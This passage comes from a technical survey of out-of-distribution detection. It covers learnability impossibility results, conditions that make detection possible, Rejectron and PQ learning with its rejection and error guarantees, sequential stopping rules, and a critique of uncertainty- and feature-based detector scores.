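Suppose now that the designer knows only that the two supports are disjoint. (The support of a distribution is the set of points around which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability.) An input within 0.1 of a training example may then be OOD. If all the OOD inputs lie in a hole 0.05 wide between normal ones, a detector with a radius of 0.1 will probably accept all of them. A radius of 0.01 would reject inputs in most of that hole, but it multiplies the bound on false alarms by ten, and the hole might be only 0.005 wide, in which case the detector would probably accept them all again.

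With 1,000 distinct training examples, there are 999 spaces between neighbouring points, and any of them might contain such a hole. A detector that accepts inputs in these spaces may miss every OOD input, but one that rejects them will reject almost every new normal input, because those also fall between the training examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri turned this into a proof that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair with disjoint supports:

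1. Take normal inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let q(y) be the probability that the algorithm's detector accepts a point y in that range.
2. For any y, construct a second pair in which every OOD input equals y and the normal inputs avoid a tiny interval around y. If the interval is small enough for the sample size, the training examples will almost certainly show no difference, so the detector still accepts y with a probability of about q(y). Its risk is at least αq(y).
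3. If the algorithm's risk never exceeds λ, then q(y) is at most λ/α for every y. In the first pair, the detector therefore accepts, on average, at most a share λ/α of normal inputs.
4. Its risk there is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Since this cannot exceed λ, it follows that λ ≥ α(1 − α).

When 10% of inputs are OOD, the bound is 9%, little better than the 10% risk of accepting everything. Letting the algorithm choose its own sample size doesn't help, because the interval can always be smaller. Detection is therefore not even non-uniformly learnable.

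For any one pair, however, a detector can eventually succeed. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), Devroye and Wise showed that the accepted region converges to the normal support if the radius shrinks towards zero more slowly than n^(−1/d). Each OOD point lies at some positive distance from the normal support, so the radius eventually becomes small enough to exclude it. But the designer cannot tell from the normal examples when that has happened, and so can never stop and state a miss rate.

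The proof also refutes a conjecture that Fang's group published in 2022. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary learning, with labelled examples of both kinds, a set of accept-or-reject rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Fang's group conjectured that OOD detection is also learnable if the VC dimension is finite and, for every pair, the set contains a rule that is nearly the best possible on both false alarms and misses. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each rule accepts every point except one. No rule rejects two points, so the VC dimension is 1, and each pair in the construction has a perfect rule. Normal examples cannot identify that rule, however many there are, though a single OOD example would.

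### Conditions that are enough

The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs in two or more dimensions.

| What the designer knows | Learnable with an open-ended sample size? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports are disjoint | No | No |
| There is a gap of more than a known τ | Yes | Yes, if normal inputs lie within a known diameter |
| Supports are disjoint, and the normal or the OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if normal inputs lie within a known diameter |
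| Supports are disjoint, and the normal support is convex | No | No |
| Supports are disjoint, the normal support is convex, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, even within a known diameter |

"Smooth" means that the density changes by at most C·rᵞ between points a distance r apart, with C and γ known (Hölder continuity). The OOD density is zero at every training example, so within a distance r of one it is at most C·rᵞ. For example, if normal inputs lie in an interval of length 1, C and γ are both 1, and the detector accepts inputs within 0.01 of a training example, then the accepted region is at most 1.02 long and the OOD density there is at most 0.01. The miss rate is therefore at most about 1%. Under this condition, OOD inputs can come arbitrarily close to normal ones, a case Fang and colleagues had left open, but their density there must be low. If the normal density is the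 smooth one instead, it must be low near any place where OOD inputs occur, so the detector accepts only regions where training examples are dense.

If the normal region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the detector can accept everything inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them, without missing any novel input. On a line, the hull is the interval from the lowest example to the highest, and by the previous section's ranking argument, a new normal input falls outside it with probability at most 2/(n + 1). In the plane, the method fails if almost all normal inputs lie exactly on a circle. The hull is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new normal input falls outside it. Requiring the distribution of normal inputs to have a density rules out the circle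 but not an extremely thin ring, so no fixed sample size is enough for all such distributions.

Fang and colleagues found other sufficient conditions. One applies when there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the input space is bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when each normal distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best possible for false alarms and misses, whichever possible OOD distribution it is paired with. With enough examples, the algorithm can identify the normal distribution and use its rule.

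Another condition limits how concentrated OOD inputs can be. Suppose that an equal mixture of normal and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout a space of finite volume, and that a set of rules with finite VC dimension contains a perfect rule for every such pair of normal and OOD distributions. An algorithm can then choose the rule that accepts the smallest region containing all the training examples. This region leaves out a share ε of normal inputs, which will be small if n is large. Normal inputs have a density of at least 2/b wherever they occur, so the volume wrongly left out is at most bε/2. The chosen region is no larger than the true one, so the volume wrongly included is also at most bε/2. The OOD density there is at most 2b, so the detector misses at most a share b²ε of OOD inputs. With b = 3 and a false alarm rate ε of 0.1%, it misses at most 0.9%.

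Fang and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently large neural network can learn detection for all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The result covers the softmax and energy scores. Digital images satisfy the condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. An algorithm that accepts only the exact images in its training set could learn in principle, but it would raise a false alarm on practically every new image.

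### The no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri explain many of the failures at a fixed sample size with a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result in learning theory. Detection is not uniformly learnable if, for sets of points of any size, the collection contains a pair for every way of dividing the points into normal and OOD and every way of distributing probability over each group.

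To see why, take an algorithm that uses N examples, and choose 3N points, of which a random 2N are normal and N are OOD, with all points equally likely within their group. The algorithm sees at most N of the normal points, so at least 2N points remain, including every OOD one, and it cannot tell which of them are OOD. A detector that accepts all the remaining points misses every OOD input and has a risk of α, while one that rejects them all rejects at least half of the normal inputs and has a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. No mixture of the two has a risk below the smaller of these numbers. When at most a third of inputs are OOD, the smaller number is α, so in the worst case the algorithm does no better than a detector that accepts everything.

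This applies even when the gap is known, because points spaced 2τ apart along an unbounded line can be divided in any way. Bounding the range removes the problem by limiting how many such points fit.

### A known family of normal regions

Instead of knowing about a gap, the designer might know that the normal region belongs to some family of shapes. According to a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues trace to Gereb-Graus in 1989, the region can be learned from normal examples alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of regions from the family has finite VC dimension. The algorithm accepts only the points that lie in every region consistent with the training examples, so it never misses a novel input.

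Intervals on a line meet this condition, since the intersection of two intervals is another interval. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include convex polygons with any number of sides. Even a rule as simple as a straight boundary in the plane cannot be learned from normal examples alone, though labelled examples of normal and novel inputs are enough.

In the 2026 paper, Ben-David and colleagues studied algorithms that must return a region from the family itself. For example, the family might consist of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i}, where i is 3 or more. Once the algorithm has seen both 1 and 2, the safe answer is {1, 2}, but that set is not in the family. The algorithm can instead return {1, 2, i} with i chosen at random from a long list, so that it is unlikely to accept any particular OOD number. They proved that learning under this restriction is possible exactly when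 the family has finite VC dimension and always allows the extra points to be spread out in this way.

### Whether real data have the needed structure

Current detectors catch many OOD images despite the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have helpful properties, such as a gap. They also note that the theorems concern the worst pair in a collection, whereas nobody picks a benchmark to make a particular algorithm fail. Both plausibly explain good test results, but an operator who wants a guarantee has to know that such a property holds for the inputs that will arrive.

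Normal data can provide some evidence about the normal distribution, such as how widely it spreads, although not about very small holes in it. It doesn't provide such evidence about the gap between normal and OOD inputs or the smoothness of the OOD density, because both depend on inputs that nobody has seen. An operator could collect OOD examples and measure how close they come to normal ones. If the closest of 10,000 is 0.3 away, the gap is at most 0.3, but it might be 0.001. More examples can only lower this upper bound, so they can refute an assumed gap but never confirm it. Averaging over possible OOD distributions would not avoid the problem, since someone would have to decide how probable each one is.

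Success on one kind of OOD input is also weak evidence of success on another, as Reehorst and Schniter's very different results for house numbers and CIFAR-100 showed. The network matters too. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared networks of similar design and accuracy and found that distance-based detectors tended to do best on those pretrained on a large general dataset, while confidence-based detectors were more competitive on those trained only for the task. Any gap that a detector relies on therefore depends partly on the network's features and may disappear when the operator changes the network.

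Seleznova and colleagues avoid assumptions about OOD inputs by redefining the task as recovering the support of the normal data and rejecting everything outside it. This makes the goal precise, but a detector that achieves it would still accept inputs from a novel class that fall inside the support. A finite sample also cannot rule out small holes in the support.

All of these theorems assume that the designer fixes the detector before any test inputs arrive. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest relaxing that assumption by giving the algorithm a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which would contain some of the OOD inputs it has to catch.

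## Rejectron: a guarantee on the errors of the whole system

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the algorithm a batch of unlabeled test inputs and changed its goal. In the learnability theorems, every OOD input the detector accepts counts as a mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues count only the combined system's wrong answers, so accepting an OOD input is not a mistake if the classifier labels it correctly.

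They call this task PQ learning. P is the distribution of the training inputs, and Q is the distribution of all the test inputs, normal ones included. A fixed true rule gives every input one of two labels, and this rule belongs to a known class of classifiers. The algorithm receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier f and a set A of accepted inputs. Two rates measure the result:

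rejection rate = probability that an input from P falls outside A

error rate = probability that an input from Q falls inside A and f labels it wrongly

An algorithm PQ-learns the class if, with enough examples, the two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P, any Q and any true rule in the class. In the example of the 10,000 inputs, the system rejected 5% of normal inputs and gave wrong answers to 4.9% of all inputs, so the two rates add up to 9.9%.

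The definition limits rejections under P because no algorithm can guarantee few rejections under Q. If the test inputs are nothing like the training data, a system that avoids errors may have to reject them all. The limit under P still rules out the useless system that rejects everything.

### Intervals on a line

Suppose the true rule labels a number positive if it lies in some unknown interval and negative otherwise. The training examples are negative up to 3.0, positive from 3.1 to 5.8, and negative again from 5.9. One end of the interval must then lie between 3.0 and 3.1 and the other between 5.8 and 5.9. A system that rejects inputs in these two gaps makes no errors, whatever Q is. Without the option to reject, its predictions there could be wrong, and every test input drawn from Q might fall in a gap. The system rejects few normal inputs, because a new one can fall in a gap only if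 it is one of the four points closest to the ends. By the ranking argument used for conformal p-values, this has probability at most 4/(n + 1).

If all the training examples are negative, the interval could lie in any of the spaces between neighbouring examples, as with the holes in the previous section. A system that rejected all these spaces would reject almost every normal input.

Unlabelled test inputs solve this problem. The system rejects any space that contains more than k of them and answers "negative" elsewhere. The hidden interval contains no training example, so it fits inside a single space. The system doesn't identify that space, but it answers at most k test inputs in any one space, so it makes at most k errors on the batch. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, that is at most 1% of the batch. The system also rejects few normal inputs. Fewer than 100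 of the 10,001 spaces can hold more than 100 test inputs, and if P is continuous, even the 100 most probable spaces together contain only about 5.6% of normal inputs on average.

### Searching for rivals

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class of classifiers whose VC dimension, defined in the previous section, is a finite number d. (For intervals on a line, d is 2.) It proceeds as follows:

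1. Train f on the labelled examples. Since the class contains the true rule, f can fit them all.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with f on every training example, find the rival g that disagrees with f on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If g disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which f and g differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop. From then on, accept an input only if f and all the rivals from earlier rounds give it the same label.

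Ordinary training can carry out the search in step 2. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as f labels it, and one copy of each remaining test input, given the opposite of f's label. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on this dataset is the rival needed in step 2, because disagreeing with f on even one training example adds n + 1 mistakes, while the test inputs can account for at most n. With n = 1,000, the dataset has about a million entries.

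The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule agrees with f on every training example, so it is always one of the possible rivals. If f mislabelled accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with f on all of those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped. This limit holds with certainty for the batch itself, even if an adversary who knows f chose every input.

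Rejectron rejects normal inputs at a rate of at most order d/(nε), apart from a logarithm. It never rejects a training example, because every rival agrees with f on all of them. Suppose it would reject s out of n fresh normal inputs. If these were pooled with the n training examples and the pool were split in half at random, all s would land in the fresh half with probability at most 1/2ˢ. After T rounds, f and the rivals can produce at most (2n)^(d(T + 1)) different sets of rejected inputs in the pool, so s is very unlikely to be much larger than d(T + 1)·log₂(2n). Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so T is below 1/ε, and dividing the limit on s by n gives the rejection rate.

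A smaller ε means fewer errors but allows more rejections. The two limits balance when ε is about √(d/n).

### How much data the guarantee needs

When the training and test distributions are the same, ordinary learning achieves an error rate of order d/n without rejecting anything. The table compares this rate with Rejectron's for d = 10. The first rows leave out constants and logarithms; the last two give Rejectron's full limits for future inputs, with δ = 5%.

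| | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, d/n | 1% | 0.01% |
| PQ learning, √(d/n) | 10% | 1% |
| Full limit on the rejection rate | 83% | 9.9% |
| Full limit on the error rate | none | 19.9% |

For the batch itself, the full limits are lower, at 5.9% each when n is 100,000. But a large neural network usually has a VC dimension far above 10, so the theorem gives no useful limit for it at realistic sample sizes.

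A better proof might improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general. In a version of their example with n = 100,000 and d = 10, normal inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 800,000, all equally likely. Test inputs come only from the first 2,828 of these, and ten of those numbers, chosen at random, are positive. The training examples will cover about one in eight of the 2,828 numbers, leaving roughly 2,500 unseen, including about nine of the positive ones. The algorithm cannot tell the unseen numbers apart. Rejecting them means rejecting about 0.31% of normal inputs, while calling them negative gives wrong answers on about 0.31% of test inputs, and calling them positive is far worse. As n grows, both percentages shrink only in proportion to √(d/n). More unlabelled inputs would not help, because the argument holds even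 if the algorithm is given Q from the start.

### How much of the test data it may reject

Although no fixed limit on rejections under Q is possible, there is one that depends on how far Q is from P:

rejection rate under Q ≤ rejection rate under P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. If Q consists of 90% normal inputs and 10% inputs of some other kind, the distance is at most 10%, so a system that rejects 2% of normal inputs rejects at most 12% of test inputs. If P and Q do not overlap, the system could reject every test input without exceeding the bound.

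The limit can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels mushrooms as edible or not. It is trained on 100 equally common species and tested on ten, also equally common, of which nine are familiar and one is new. The distance between P and Q is 0.91, mostly because the nine familiar species are ten times as common in the test data as in training. But a system that rejects no familiar species will reject only the new one, which makes up 10% of the test images. A second bound covers this case. If inputs are at most Λ times as probable under Q as under P, rejections of those inputs under Q are at most Λ times the rejection rate under P. Λ is 10 for the familiar species, so a system that rejects 0.5% of training-type images rejects at most 15% of the test images, 5% showing familiar species and 10% showing the new one.

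### When no classifier is perfect

The proof assumes that the class contains a classifier that is right on every input, which is rarely true in practice. If the best classifier in the class instead has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, no algorithm can guarantee that the rejection and error rates add up to less than √(η/8), even with unlimited data. When η is 1%, this bound is about 3.5%.

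Rejectron can achieve error and rejection rates of order √η if the designer knows η and uses it to reduce the penalty for disagreeing with f on training examples. The proven limits are again much higher than √η itself. With η = 1% and unlimited data, √η is 10%, but the limits are about 30% for errors and 57% for rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially difficult for tasks on which machine learning cannot reach a low error rate.

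Random errors in the training labels are easier to handle. If each label is wrong with a probability below some known value under one half, the algorithm can train a classifier on a much larger noisy set, use that classifier to correct the labels of the n examples, and then run Rejectron as before.

### A detector that ignores the labels

URejectron, a second algorithm in the same paper, uses only the training inputs and the unlabelled test inputs. In each round it looks for two classifiers that agree on every training input but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they differ. The true rule and any classifier that fits the training labels agree on every training input, so they form such a pair whenever they disagree on many test inputs. The limits for the batch are therefore the same as Rejectron's, and they apply to any classifier in the class that fits the training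 data, even one trained separately.

However, URejectron may reject test inputs whose classification can be determined from the training labels. In the interval example, suppose many test inputs lie between two neighbouring positive examples at 4.5 and 4.6. Every interval that contains both examples also contains those inputs, so Rejectron accepts them. URejectron doesn't use the examples' labels, so it can compare a tiny interval around the test inputs with another in an empty space elsewhere. Both intervals label every training input negative, but they disagree on the test inputs, so URejectron rejects them. Searching over pairs of classifiers is also a harder training problem than searching for one rival.

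### Two tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified, single-round URejectron on images of handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). On new lower-case images, a random forest was wrong 3.6% of the time and a neural network 1.3%. The detector was a second model trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, and it rejected the inputs that looked most clearly like test inputs.

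Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the "natural" test, the other half were capitals of the same eight letters, labeled the same as their lower-case versions. In the "adversarial" test, the other half came from an imaginary attacker who found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 out of 256 brightness levels. Each copy looks normal by itself, but finding 3,000 of them in the same test set is suspicious.

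For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a 2019 method that trains a network to classify and reject without seeing any test inputs.

| Inputs | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate presumably describes the attacker's copies alone, since SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes on the ordinary letters in the other half. SelectiveNet did very well on the capitals, but an attacker can find a single accepted error and repeat it to defeat any method that fixes its accepted region in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues' curves for URejectron show that a suitable threshold gave few rejections of lower-case letters and few errors in both tests.

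Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, added an experiment in which classifiers learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using only the digits 0 to 5. Half of the test images showed 6 to 9. URejectron again had a better trade-off between rejections and errors than SelectiveNet. These are small, clean problems, and the single-round version lacks the full theoretical guarantee. With simple classifiers such as half-planes, it can miss a dense cluster of test inputs that no straight line separates from the training data.

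### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if the true rule stays the same between training and testing. If a country changes its law on which images are illegal, a classifier trained under the old law may make any number of errors on images the system accepts.

This requirement also excludes many novel classes. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from before 2019, which contain no cases of COVID-19. If the task is to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, the guarantee covers the new disease, because the existing label "abnormal" is correct for it. The guarantee does not cover the elephant shown to a classifier of horses and giraffes, because neither label is correct. Every rival might label the elephant "giraffe", and Rejectron would then accept the picture. In the experiments, the capitals and the new digits also all had correct labels among the existing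 classes.

Rejectron also needs test inputs in large batches. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that both the labelled and the unlabelled sample must be of order d/ε² if an adversary may choose the test inputs. Some applications can wait for a batch to accumulate. A website might check a day's uploads together and remove images afterwards, and a hospital could still learn from a cluster of unusual scans discovered a month late. Once Rejectron has processed one batch, its accepted region also works for single inputs, provided they come from the same Q. If Q changes, the operator needs a new batch.

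Finally, the system may reject most inputs, and the rejections may fall mainly on people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

### A fixed price for rejection

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, replaced the two separate rates with a single cost. An error costs 1 and a rejection costs a smaller amount c, an approach that goes back to Chow's work on selective classification (classification with an option to decline), which began in 1957. The average cost on the test inputs is then

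c × share rejected + share accepted and labelled wrongly

Their algorithm treats every classifier that fits the training data as a possible true rule. It chooses which test inputs to reject to minimize the highest loss under any of these rules, and it may reject an input with a probability between 0 and 1.

To see why this works, suppose an adversary has replaced some of the test inputs and an imaginary operator knows which ones. The operator could reject exactly those, at a price of c each. The remaining inputs are normal, so any two classifiers that fit the training data will disagree on only a small share of them, of order d/n. Since the algorithm minimises the highest possible cost, its own guarantee must be at least as good as the operator's. When test inputs come from a distribution Q, the result is

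expected cost ≤ c·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n

With d = 10, n = 100,000, a distance of 10% and c = 0.1, the limit is about 1.4%. With only 1,000 examples it is 24%.

The second term is of order d/n, as in ordinary learning, instead of √(d/n). This does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns errors under Q plus rejections under P, because Kalai and Kanade count only errors and rejections under Q. In the whole-number example, P and Q hardly overlap, so their limit allows a loss of nearly c. They also derive limits on the two PQ rates similar to Rejectron's, but Rejectron's limits do not imply theirs. An operator who can say how bad a rejection is relative to an error, as a hospital perhaps can, therefore gets a better guarantee from their method.

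### Rejecting the whole test distribution

Rejectron assumes that we can find the best classifier for any dataset, which can take impractically long. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that PQ learning for arbitrary distributions is equivalent to a problem that researchers believe takes time exponential in the square root of the number of features. This holds even for half-spaces, which are classifiers that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary.

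Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS) makes the task easier by letting the algorithm reject the whole test distribution. If it doesn't reject, it must return a classifier that is accurate on that distribution. It has to accept if P and Q are the same. Earlier TDS algorithms were fast, but they compared averages of the features and their products so strictly that even a tiny shift could make them reject everything. The tolerant version from Goel and colleagues must accept if the total variation distance between P and Q is at most of order ε. If 10% of a hospital's scans come from a new machine and ε is 1%, a tolerant TDS algorithm may reject every scan, while a PQ algorithm would reject at most about 11% of them.

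The same paper gives the first PQ algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of features for a fixed ε. They look for a polynomial whose squared values are much larger on average over the test inputs than over the training distribution, remove the inputs where those values are largest, and repeat until no such polynomial remains. Nearly all the removed inputs are outliers.

The algorithms' speed depends on knowing the distribution of the training data, for example that the features follow a standard bell curve. Learning half-spaces with m features then takes time of about m to the power log(1/ε) if some half-space makes no errors. Otherwise, the exponent grows to about 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms, so these algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest.

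### Knowing when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to systems that make a series of decisions, such as self-driving cars. The algorithm receives an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states the expert visited in the test environment. For instance, dashcam footage from a new city shows where the cars went but not the steering commands. The algorithm must return a policy, which chooses an action in each state, and a rule for stopping. The system should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, the loss it accumulates before stopping should be close to the expert's.

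Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would work, but it would need H² times as many recorded trajectories, or 10,000 times as many for a 100-step task. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead selects a small set of "validators", policies that agree with the expert's recorded actions throughout training. The system stops the first time any validator would take a different action from its own policy.

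A small set is enough because of another ranking argument. If K validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution over policies, then by symmetry the challenger disagrees before every validator with probability at most 1/(K + 1). By a standard theorem about two-player games, there is therefore a random choice of validators that achieves this bound against every possible challenger, including the expert's true policy. With K = 99, the validators would stop too late on at most 1% of the recorded test trajectories on average. When policies are deterministic, the stopping rate and the excess cost (relative to the maximum cost of a trajectory) both shrink like the square root of (log N)/n, where N is the number of policies in the class.

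If the expert acts partly at random, two policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron then adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold, which requires more data. Goel and colleagues proved that the number of labelled trajectories must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, while their own method may need 1/ε⁵, and they leave the gap open. They also analysed the case where the expert takes over after the stop, as when a car returns control to its driver. Their limit then covers the total loss over the whole journey, including any trouble the system caused before handing over.

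## What common detector scores measure: a 2025 critique and its tests

Rejectron needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs, but most detectors don't. They compute a score from a classifier trained only on normal data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no such score can be reliable, because it doesn't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Uncertainty scores, such as MSP or energy, measure how confident the classifier is in its choice of label. Feature scores, such as Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, measure how far an input lies from the training data in the classifier's internal representation.

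A network trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what a dog looks like. If a dog has the features that the network uses to distinguish trucks from cars, the network will confidently classify it as a truck. People can easily tell the three apart, so Li and colleagues attribute the error to the method rather than the difficulty of the task.

### Uncertainty scores

A normal input can leave the classifier uncertain because several labels fit it. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object, such as a keyboard on a desk, and the classifier divides its confidence between labels that are all correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes that ImageNet-1K lacks. Uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. A detector that rejects uncertain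 predictions will therefore reject many of these normal photographs along with the novel ones. Some of those rejections may still be useful, since an uncertain classifier is more often wrong, but they do not show that an input is OOD.

The opposite mistake occurs when the classifier is confident about a novel input. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. Its confidence on the dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks. A much larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, was also often very confident about pictures of striped patterns, and all the uncertainty scores detected those pictures about as well as guessing would.

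Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones. Three other uncertainty scores missed over 60%. The table shows MSP's miss rates, in per cent, for three of the classifiers. DINOv2 is a very large network pretrained on 142 million images.

| Classifier | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
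| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on normal pairs. Uncertainty scores missed 95% to 96% of the pairs in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, where a random score would have missed 95%. However, SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so this is covariate shift, and accepting the pairs may be the right decision. The scores also missed 83% to 88% of the pairs in QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, and this is stronger evidence against them.

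### Feature scores and irreducible errors

To test feature scores, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they added dogs as a novel class, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

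Li and colleagues call such errors irreducible. A score computed from the features must give the same value to any two inputs with the same features, so no formula can tell them apart. The total variation distance from the previous section gives the exact limit. At any threshold, the share of novel inputs a detector rejects can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the distance between the two feature distributions. If that distance is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 5%, the detector catches at most 35% of novel inputs. The learnability theorems showed how overlapping distributions harm detection. Here the classifier creates the overlap by discarding information not needed for classification, even though the pictures themselves don't overlap. Uncertainty scores have the same limit, since the network computes its logits from the features.

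To estimate the irreducible error on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features of both normal and OOD images. They treated the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible. This gap is an estimate, not a proven limit, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If OOD images surrounded the normal ones evenly, the oracle would do no better than guessing, while a distance score might separate the two groups perfectly.

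Even when the features do contain the difference, variation in other features can hide it from a distance score. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). Novel inputs that differ by five standard deviations in one direction have a squared distance that averages 25 higher. With 32 dimensions, the standard deviation for normal inputs is 8 and the AUROC is roughly 95%. With 2,048 dimensions, the size of ResNet-50's feature vector, the standard deviation is 64 and the AUROC falls to about 61%. The other 2,047 directions add only noise, and they also cause false alarms because a normal image with slightly unusual values in many of them ends up far from the centre.

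Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for each OOD dataset. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. A designer can't do this in practice, because choosing the number of directions requires OOD examples, and the choice doesn't carry over to other OOD datasets. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

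### Attempted remedies

Hybrid scores combine features and logits so that each might detect inputs the other misses. Li and colleagues tested ViM, an established hybrid, and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis score and MSP. Both often helped on Textures but had no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the two scores cannot reveal a novel input that looks normal in both the features and the logits.

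Larger models trained on more data do better because they learn more features, including some that separate novel classes from known ones. Progress was slow on ImageNet-OOD, where even the largest DINOv2 network had an irreducible error of over 5%, as measured by the oracle, and the best of six scores fell well short of the oracle. A few models did much better, but their pretraining had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come, so the "novel" classes were not new to them. Higher accuracy does not replace such exposure. Krumpl and colleagues found that training on blended images, a common way to raise accuracy, compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between normal and OOD inputs.

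Some designers want to separate the uncertainty in an ambiguous photograph, which remains however much data they collect, from "epistemic" uncertainty about which model is right. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for unfamiliar inputs and low for familiar but ambiguous ones. Bayesian methods estimate it by averaging over many plausible settings of the network, and ensembles by training several networks. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears with enough normal data, even though novel inputs can still arrive. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its detection of novel inputs got worse as they added training data, approaching that of an ordinary classifier.

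The objection applies to models whose parameters can be determined with enough normal data, like that last layer, but not to every model. A Gaussian process, for example, can stay uncertain far from its training examples, however many it has. But that distance depends on the features it uses, and if dogs look like cats in those features, its predictions will be as confident for dogs as for cats.

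Outlier exposure uses sample OOD inputs in training. The classifier learns to give correct labels to normal inputs and equal confidence in every class to outliers, with a weight α on the second part:

loss = error on normal inputs + α × distance from equal confidence on outliers

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5 and a varied set of small photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the novel-class datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The training also reduced accuracy on known classes by more than 10% under covariate shift, such as blur or noise. A hospital that wants its classifier to keep working after it buys a new scanner might reasonably decide against this training.

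The last remedy is to add an "other" class and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but it did not recognise hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The designer has to know roughly which outliers will turn up, and Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for applications like self-driving.

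### Density models

A density model seems to address the question directly, because it learns how probable each input is under the normal distribution. It supplies only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal)

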